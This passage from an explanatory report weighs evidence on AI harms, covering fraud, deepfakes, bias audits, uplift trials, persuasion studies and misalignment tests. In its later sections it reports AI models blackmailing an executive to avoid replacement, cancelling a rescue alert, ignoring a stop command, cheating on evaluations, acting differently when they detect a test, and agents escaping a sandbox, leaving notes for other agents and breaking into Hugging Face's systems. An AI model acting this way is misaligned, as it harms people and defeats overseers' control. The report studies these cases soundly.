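| Sexual imagery without consent | Yes | Yes, it made the images | Unknown |
| Cyberattacks by criminals and states | Yes | It assisted human attackers, to an unclear extent | Unknown |
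| Discrimination | Yes, in a few official findings; many other cases are allegations | Often together with human rules and decisions | Unknown, and easy to miss |
| Harm linked to chatbots | Yes, including deaths | Disputed | Unknown |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Yes, in some countries and occupations | Unproven | Well measured for jobs, but not for AI's share |

### Fraud and impersonation

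The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers internet crime complaints in the United States, was the first in the series with a section on AI. Victims filed 22,364 AI-linked complaints and reported losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. By comparison, the FBI put losses from romance scams, with or without AI, at $929 million. The average loss in an AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

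SecureWorld describes the $893 million as a minimum, and the FBI itself said the figure could be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported. Victims fooled by a good voice clone may not mention AI in their complaints because they don't realize it was used. The figure could also be too high. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, and some investment scams offer the public supposed AI trading platforms. A complaint that mentions AI only because the criminals claimed to be selling it doesn't show that they used it.

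Surveys can include victims who never went to the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated that scams of all kinds cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The estimate comes from a representative sample of more than 5,100 adults. About 300 of them, or 6%, had been scammed that year. Most lost $500 or less, but the average loss was $5,578, so a few very large losses strongly influence the total.

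The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is almost exactly seven times the $893 million reported to the FBI, and the federation estimated that all online scams and crimes cost about seven times what people reported. It therefore appears to assume that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as likely as other victims to report their losses. That may be right, but the larger figure adds no new evidence about AI.

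The harm is clear, but AI's contribution to it is harder to measure. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The software may have made the callers more convincing, but the scam also took a lot of human work, with separate teams for finding targets, handling new ones and returning to old ones. Criminals also ran romance scams long before AI voice changers existed.

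Scam attempts are far more common than losses. In one poll, 58% of American adults said they receive suspected scam messages, calls or advertisements every day (Claims Journal, *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?*, 2026). Hardly any of them could tell whether AI had written the messages.

### Sexual imagery without consent

AI's role is clearest in fake sexual images, because the image would not exist in that form without the software. Making one by editing photographs used to take skill and time. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites carrying AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 people, including celebrities and politicians, according to the OECD.

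Many victims are not famous. Atherton lists cases from schools in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania in which pupils allegedly made or shared fake nude images of classmates. A court in Egypt reportedly convicted a man of blackmailing a relative with fabricated sexual material. American prosecutors have begun to use the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, and accuse a New Jersey man of posting hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. Charges like these are unproven until a court rules, but the court usually has to decide who made or posted the images, not whether AI can produce them.

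Nobody knows how many people are affected. Atherton's three-month list has only 12 records in this category, and a single large secondary school could have more cases than that in a bad year. Pupils share such images in private chats and many victims never find out, so the records are very weak evidence of how often the harm occurs, though they are strong evidence that it does occur.

### Cyberattacks by criminals and states

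The evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for AI-assisted attacks comes largely from security analyses by AI companies. These companies can see what customers ask their models to do, but not what attackers do with freely downloadable models on their own computers. They also decide which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to hide misuse of their products and to advertise how well they catch offenders.

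The AI Incident Database lists more specific cases. In July 2026, an operator nicknamed JADEPUFFER, which locks or steals data for ransom, reportedly used a language model to attack a live database. That same month, an intruder reportedly used AI-assisted methods to break into an Amazon cloud environment for extortion. Google alleges that a group called the Outsider Enterprise used its Gemini model to build fake websites for text-message scams.

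To judge what AI added, investigators would need to know whether these people could have carried out the same attack without it, and how much longer it would have taken. Public accounts rarely include that comparison. The World Internet Conference cites research that generative AI increases the speed, scale and complexity of attacks, which suggests it mostly helps attackers do more of what they already did. The FBI reports $1.3 billion in losses from personal data breaches in 2025 but gives no separate figure for breaches that involved AI. In some cases, AI agents broke into outside systems without orders from a criminal, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. These cases are evidence about control of AI rather than misuse.

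### Discrimination in hiring, credit, policing and welfare

A few cases have ended in official action. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lawsuit that accused it of programming its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the commission, one rejected applicant got an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth, which few people would think to try. The software seems to have followed a simple hand-written rule, so the case shows automated discrimination but is little evidence of what more advanced systems learn from data.

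In 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. The state alleged that the company's AI lending model disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegation.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal produced firmer findings. The country's data protection authority found that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked claims as risky. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and imposed a fine of €2.75 million in 2021. Software selected people for scrutiny, but officials chose the data, and rules made by people also contributed to the harshness of the wider scandal.

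Police cases raise the same problem of shared responsibility. Atherton lists Kimberlee Williams, whom Maryland police allegedly wrongfully arrested based on a facial-recognition lead, and Robert Dillon, who was arrested in Florida after an allegedly false match. If these accounts are correct, the software suggested the wrong person and the police then failed to check properly. Neither case by itself proves bias, because a system can also misidentify people from groups for which its error rate is low. Showing bias would require comparing error rates between groups.

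The allegations in two recent employment disputes are still unproven. In one, Eightfold AI allegedly scored job applicants for employers without telling the applicants, so the complaint is mainly about secrecy. In the other, Meta's AI-assisted redundancy process allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees on legally protected leave.

The two categories in Atherton's roundup that would hold most discrimination cases, public-sector decisions and economic harms, have 13 of the 148 records between them, and several of those concern other subjects such as fuel prices. Scams have 27. These counts don't show that discrimination is less common than fraud, because fraud is easier for victims to notice. People soon know when their savings disappear, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and would need other people's results to recognise a pattern. Researchers can test for such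 patterns with matched applications, but incident databases mostly depend on complaints.

### Harm linked to chatbots

Some chatbot failures, such as citations of court cases that do not exist, are easy to trace because a judge can look them up. Atherton's list includes several lawyers whom American courts punished over invented citations. It also includes a brief from the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that reportedly contained AI-generated errors. In India, a company law tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in its own decision.

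Cause is much harder to establish when a chatbot talks to a person in distress. In Lebanon, the parents of a 15-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death and failed to intervene, according to the AI Incident Database. Other records concern a suicide in Montreal, a suicide attempt in California and a school stabbing in Finland that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Saved conversations can show exactly what the chatbot wrote, which is evidence that most cases of alleged influence lack, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot.

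Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In their complaints, they say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

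These suits show that public lawyers in nine states think the evidence is strong enough to bring to court, but the claims in them are not court findings. Even if the states win, a court could decide that a company misled its customers without deciding whether the chatbot caused a particular death.

The number of tragic cases also cannot show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In a group that large, thousands of people will die by suicide in any year, whatever software they use, and many will have talked to a chatbot beforehand. To measure any effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who use chatbots more and less. Chatbots may also talk some people out of harming themselves, and incident reports do not record those cases.

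Stanford HAI describes research on more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had posted in an online community. The researchers found six types of harm, from verbal abuse to encouragement of self-harm, and distinguished cases in which the chatbot started the harm from those in which it went along with the user. The excerpts include harms that a lawsuit over one death would miss, but they can't be used to estimate how common those harms are, because people tend to post unusual conversations.

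### Jobs for young workers

Employment statistics include people who never complain, whom incident databases can miss. A Bank of Korea study published in August 2026 used administrative records to examine youth employment. According to figures that the World Internet Conference cites, youth employment fell by 285,000, and industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, or about 94%. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries.

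This pattern is what one would expect if AI had taken over the simpler tasks that employers used to give beginners, while experienced staff became more valuable. It also makes a general slump in those industries a less likely explanation. But the bank could not isolate AI's effect, and it noted that other influences, such as changes in hiring, were also at work.

Other explanations fit too. South Korea has fewer young people each year, which lowers youth employment whatever employers do. If most young Koreans already worked in the exposed industries, any decline would have fallen mainly there. A company that hires fewer graduates because business is uncertain will also end up with an older workforce. A better test would compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times, or follow the same occupations in several countries. Comparisons between countries have so far given mixed results,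 as the UN panel's contrast between the United States and Denmark showed.

There is therefore strong evidence that fewer young people have jobs in these Korean industries, but only suggestive evidence that AI is a reason. Companies' own explanations don't help much, because managers who want to cut costs may find it convenient to attribute job cuts to AI, and others may prefer not to mention it.

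### What the records miss

Gradual harms are hard to record because they produce no distinct incident. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These pupils did better in practice, but once they lost the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than pupils who had never had AI help. If the same thing happens in ordinary schools, newspapers will not report it as an event, because nothing goes wrong on any particular day. The weakening of independent judgement, dependence on a few suppliers and the slow spread of surveillance are just as hard to record.

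Harms in places with little press coverage also rarely get recorded, as Atherton's search in Kosovo showed. Formal reporting could fill some of these gaps, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. The AI Incident Database is modelled partly on aviation, where airlines and regulators also know how many flights take off and can therefore calculate how often incidents occur. AI developers know roughly how many conversations or tasks their systems handle, but researchers can rarely match those figures with reports of harm.

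A disaster that has never happened cannot appear in any of these sources, and its absence is much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Extinction could never appear in them, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose that AI had the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year and that four years had passed without one. At 95% confidence, this would rule out only an annual chance above about 53%. Any lower chance, including zero, would still fit the record. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because the systems of 2026 can do much more than those of 2022.

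Investigators can learn about larger failures from smaller ones if the same weakness causes both. In February 2026, an agent reportedly ignored a command to stop deleting someone's emails. The same fault would matter more in an agent that controlled a power grid. How much more depends on the grid's other safeguards and on how far the agent would go, which investigators can't determine from a record of deleted emails.

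## Controlled tests of bias, misuse and model behaviour

Records of harm rarely show what would have happened without AI. In a controlled test, researchers change one thing, such as the name on a job application or a person's access to a chatbot, keep the rest the same and measure the difference. They have tested for biased decisions and learning loss, as well as for weapons-related skills and AI agents that act against the organisations using them, so both the AI ethics and AI safety communities can cite experiments in support of their concerns. Some of these experiments resemble the situations that worry people much more closely than others do.

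| Concern | What researchers compare | Main gap between the test and ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Decisions on identical cases with a different name or group | Employers and hospitals add their own instructions, software and human reviewers |
| Weaker learning | Examination results of pupils who practised with and without AI | A few lessons in one school |
| Persuasion | Opinions of people who did and did not talk to a persuasive chatbot | Researchers pay people to take part |
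| Misuse | Success at a task with and without AI help | Real attackers need materials, must avoid detection and can take longer |
| Misalignment | A model's actions with and without a reason to misbehave | Researchers invent the whole situation |

### Bias in face analysis and hiring

The best-known early audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each one by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. These results applied directly to products on sale, but they soon went out of date. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*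 (2019), all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

A photograph in such a test has a known correct answer, but a job application usually doesn't. Researchers therefore use a paired audit, in which a system judges two applications that are identical except for the applicants' names, which suggest different groups. Suppose a model screens 100 pairs, each with one name typical of White Americans and one typical of Black Americans. It accepts both applicants in 60 pairs, rejects both in 30, accepts only the White-named applicant in 7 and only the Black-named applicant in 3. The acceptance rates are 67% and 63%, and the four-point gap comes entirely from the ten split decisions. A 7-to-3 split is not enough to establish bias, because ten fair coin tosses would come out at least that uneven about a third of the time.

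In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of audit on 14 large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), using 24,024 pairs for each. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and told each model to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only one of the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 510 of the 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If the choice in those 1,396 pairs had been random, each group would have been favoured in about 698, and the count would hardly ever have differed from that by more than 60, so chance cannot explain the result.

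Human employers discriminate to a similar degree. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White-sounding names.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models with results favoured women. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair. They suspect that developers' efforts to align later models with human values caused the reversal. That is plausible, but the audit included only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any company trained its models.

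A small average gap can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, made different decisions within 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, leaving a gap of 3 points, but the model had still rejected applicants because of their names.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when models only summarised applications for someone else to judge. In nearly a million summaries by four models, the facts stayed largely the same whatever the candidate's name, but the evaluative language varied subtly, mainly in the most extreme cases. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made outcomes less stable but did not consistently harm one group, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

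### Why bias audits disagree

Other audits have found bias in different directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, hiring and salary recommendations across 750,000 prompts favoured names that sounded White and female. In another, which used 42 versions of a request for advice, Black women received the least advantageous answers. In a third, hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the prompt's wording.

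The same review describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their analysis plan before collecting data. They changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank candidates instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did. This may be partly because a ranking forces a choice between two equal candidates, while a rating allows a tie.

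Medical audits often state the patient's group directly. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case came in 32 versions, one with no social information and 31 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or wealthy. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as doctors judged appropriate. They also suggested advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

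Some of these differences could be justified, since homelessness affects what care a person needs after leaving hospital, but it is much harder to think of a medical reason to scan richer patients more.

The results of bias audits apply fairly well to real decisions because the audits test models that employers and hospitals can already buy. But few recruiters ask a model for a one-word answer about an applicant, and a person may overrule the software. The audits show that otherwise identical people can get different decisions, but the results depend too much on the model, the prompt and the form of the question to support a general claim that AI favours any one group. To find out whether a particular employer's system discriminates, as regulators have alleged in several cases, an auditor would have to test that system with its actual settings.

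### Effects on learning

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) describes the experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils, whose examination scores fell by about 17% after they lost their AI tutor. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish school to practise mathematics with ordinary materials, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a modified version of the chatbot. The third group changes how the result should be read, because its version gave hints the designers had prepared with teachers and avoided giving the answer.

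In practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% better. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than pupils who had never had AI, but did not seem to realise they had learned less. Users of the hint-giving version did about as well as pupils who had never had AI. The harm therefore came from a particular way of using AI, probably copying answers, and changing the chatbot's design largely removed it.

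This is a strong experiment because it took place in real classrooms and covered part of the normal curriculum. Its main limits are that it involved only one school and lasted a short time. Over several years, pupils might learn to use a chatbot more sensibly or come to depend on it more. A mathematics examination also does not measure the wider loss of independent judgement that some groups fear, although the result shows one way such a loss could begin.

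### Persuasion

The largest persuasion study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and compared participants' opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

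Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the message to the individual, which people often fear most. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

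In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had measured for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted opposing voters by about 10 points.

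The persuasion results apply less well to real life than those of the classroom experiment. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for several minutes, while a political campaign has to get people's attention first. Opposing campaigns would also use chatbots, and voters hear from friends and journalists between talking to a chatbot and voting. These differences may be one reason Bengio and colleagues found little sign of widespread manipulation in the real world.

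### How an uplift trial works

In research on misuse, "uplift" means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task, usually with internet access, but let only one group use AI. Without the group that lacks AI, a novice's success with a chatbot would prove little, because a search engine might have been enough.

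Uplift in biology is large when the work takes place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers written questions and coding problems with both medical and harmful uses. Novices answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The paper puts the improvement at 4.16 times, but that figure compares odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The trial had only 57 novices, according to a table of earlier research in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

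Models can also do very well without a human partner. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that written questions don't test, so researchers set up a trial in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The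 other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

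In a later analysis combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances. The trial makes a very large uplift from those models unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

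Other experts also overestimated both what the novices could do and how much AI would help them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts from this companion research as 12% without AI and 27% with it.

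### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans questioned some readers' conclusion that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier that a chatbot cannot remove. They had read participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked.

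Twelve participants succeeded at this task, which is 21% of the 56 participants but 41% of the 29 who made the right choices. Hands-on skill looks like the main obstacle on the first figure, but bad advice accounts for more of the failure on the second. The second figure may overstate the ability of novices in general, because those who made the right choices may also have been the most able. Still, the explanation matters a good deal for the future. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the 2025 models' mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions, whereas manual skill would not improve with each new model.

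Other evidence suggests greater uplift. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These results don't necessarily contradict the trial, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out and different laboratory tasks demand different skills. Smaller trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, found that the AI group tended to do better, but it had only ten participants.

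A more recent trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a model that people could already use, instead of with the internet. This comparison tests whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but it doesn't measure how large that danger already is. The participants only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

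An attacker would face problems that Hong and colleagues removed, such as finding a laboratory and buying materials without attracting attention. But the participants could not study at home or ask an expert, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help and could spot a model's errors more easily. It is the best evidence about what mid-2025 models did for novices without expert help, but weak evidence about what the models of December 2026 could do for anyone.

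### Tests of cyberattack skills

The difference between AI helping a person and AI doing the work itself is clearest in computing. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run an uplift trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

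The models' own safeguards may have reduced the uplift. Models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of these participants needed at least three follow-up messages. Novices benefited most at the start of an attack, when AI seemed to give them basic skills or the confidence to continue.

The trial's results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human operators needed no hacking knowledge and did little more than deal with processes that had stopped responding.

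The person contributed almost nothing, so this was no longer an uplift trial in the usual sense. It shows that a careful study of people using chatbots can badly underestimate a risk once AI agents can do the whole task. A similar change would take longer in biology, where a person or machine still has to do the physical work.

AISI's tests show how quickly the agents improved. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. These tasks test separate skills, so the institute also built "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where an attack takes many connected steps. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely (6 out of 10 is consistent with a true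 rate of about 31% to 83%), but the successes prove that the model could complete both ranges.

Those networks were small and undefended, and each test began after the attacker had got in. In July 2026, AISI wrote that its ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected organisation, and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

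AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so it measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Defenders can also use AI, so a test without them cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include people who try to detect and stop the attack. Even so, cyber results apply to real conditions better than biology results do, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one.

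### Anthropic's fictional companies

Misuse trials start with a person who wants to do harm, while misalignment tests examine whether a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with a harmless business goal read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

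Many models wrote to the executive threatening to expose the affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's goal, no model resorted to blackmail. This shows that the pressure in the scenario caused the behaviour, not just access to a secret. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not stop it.

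In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. A YouTube creator turned this scenario into a headline about murder. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived.

The blackmail scenario was artificial too. The compromising message was easy to find, nearly everything in the inbox was relevant to the plot, and the researchers had deliberately blocked most peaceful ways for the model to protect its goal. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said they knew of no case of this behaviour in actual use.

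Some later results come from settings closer to an agent's ordinary work. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that the target relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Two months earlier, the institute had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a loophole may not have the skill that its score suggests. The cheating is also evidence of how models behave in tests that were not designed to provoke it.

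### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model can detect that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people 0.92. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In April, AISI placed an agent in a closed test environment and found that, despite precautions, it could name the institute and identify one of its human operators.

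Lynch and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought it was in a test by telling it to consider whether its situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues provide better evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They altered models' reasoning to make the models more or less aware that they were being tested, and found that greater awareness led to less covert misbehaviour.

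A model may therefore do well in a safety test only because it detected the test. Developers could instead monitor models after release, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Sceptics argue that these experiments reveal more about their designers than about AI. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from AISI, compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a clear theory to test. A language model has learned from many stories, so if it is given a secret, a threat and a deadline, blackmail is the obvious continuation. On this view, the 96% figure reflects the scenario used,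 and a different scenario would have produced a different figure.

Defenders of these tests usually reply that a test need only show that a behaviour is possible. A crash test likewise shows what happens in a collision without predicting how often collisions occur. These experiments made untenable the previously reasonable belief that safety training would prevent a commercial model from ever blackmailing its user. It also makes little practical difference whether the model was following a story, because a real executive would receive the same email. Rare behaviour matters when use is heavy enough. An agent that did something harmful in one task in a million would do so 100 times a day if it handled 100 million tasks daily.

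This reply refutes the claim that models cannot behave this way, but it does not establish the one-in-a-million figure, or any other. A behaviour that needs ten unlikely conditions at once may never occur outside a laboratory. Blackmail over email also does not show that a model could evade human control for long, and the long-term risk of takeover depends on that ability.

Several kinds of evidence could separate a real tendency from a product of the script:

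- *Less artificial scenarios.* Researchers can add irrelevant emails, soften the wording and give the model an honest way to object. If the misbehaviour disappears as soon as an honest option exists, the script probably caused it.
- *Tests built from real work.* A recorded task from ordinary use, with one detail changed, gives a model fewer clues that it is in a test.
- *Predictions made in advance.* Researchers could publish how often they expect a model to break a certain rule, then compare the forecast with logs of its actual use. This would be the most convincing check, but it depends on companies that hold the logs.

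The same objection applies to bias audits, since hardly any employers choose staff by asking a chatbot for a one-word answer. The objection is weaker there because an auditor can already repeat the test in an employer's own software. Nobody can repeat a misalignment test on the much more capable systems that the AI safety community worries about most, so the results always need further argument that they apply to those systems.

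Misbehaviour is harder to dismiss as the result of a scripted scenario when nobody staged it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

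## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and its rival readings

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had set up a hacking test but had not planned for the agents to leave it, and nobody ordered the break-in or directed its steps. Most earlier evidence about loss of control came from staged tests.

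People mostly agree on the main facts of the incident but disagree about what they mean. The UN's scientific panel treats it as a case of misalignment in a real system. Some of the panel's critics see it as a dangerous test that a company ran carelessly.

### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access, and left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal server, and they escaped through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, though agents running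 GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The two companies' statements give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking others for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and begin to exchange messages. |
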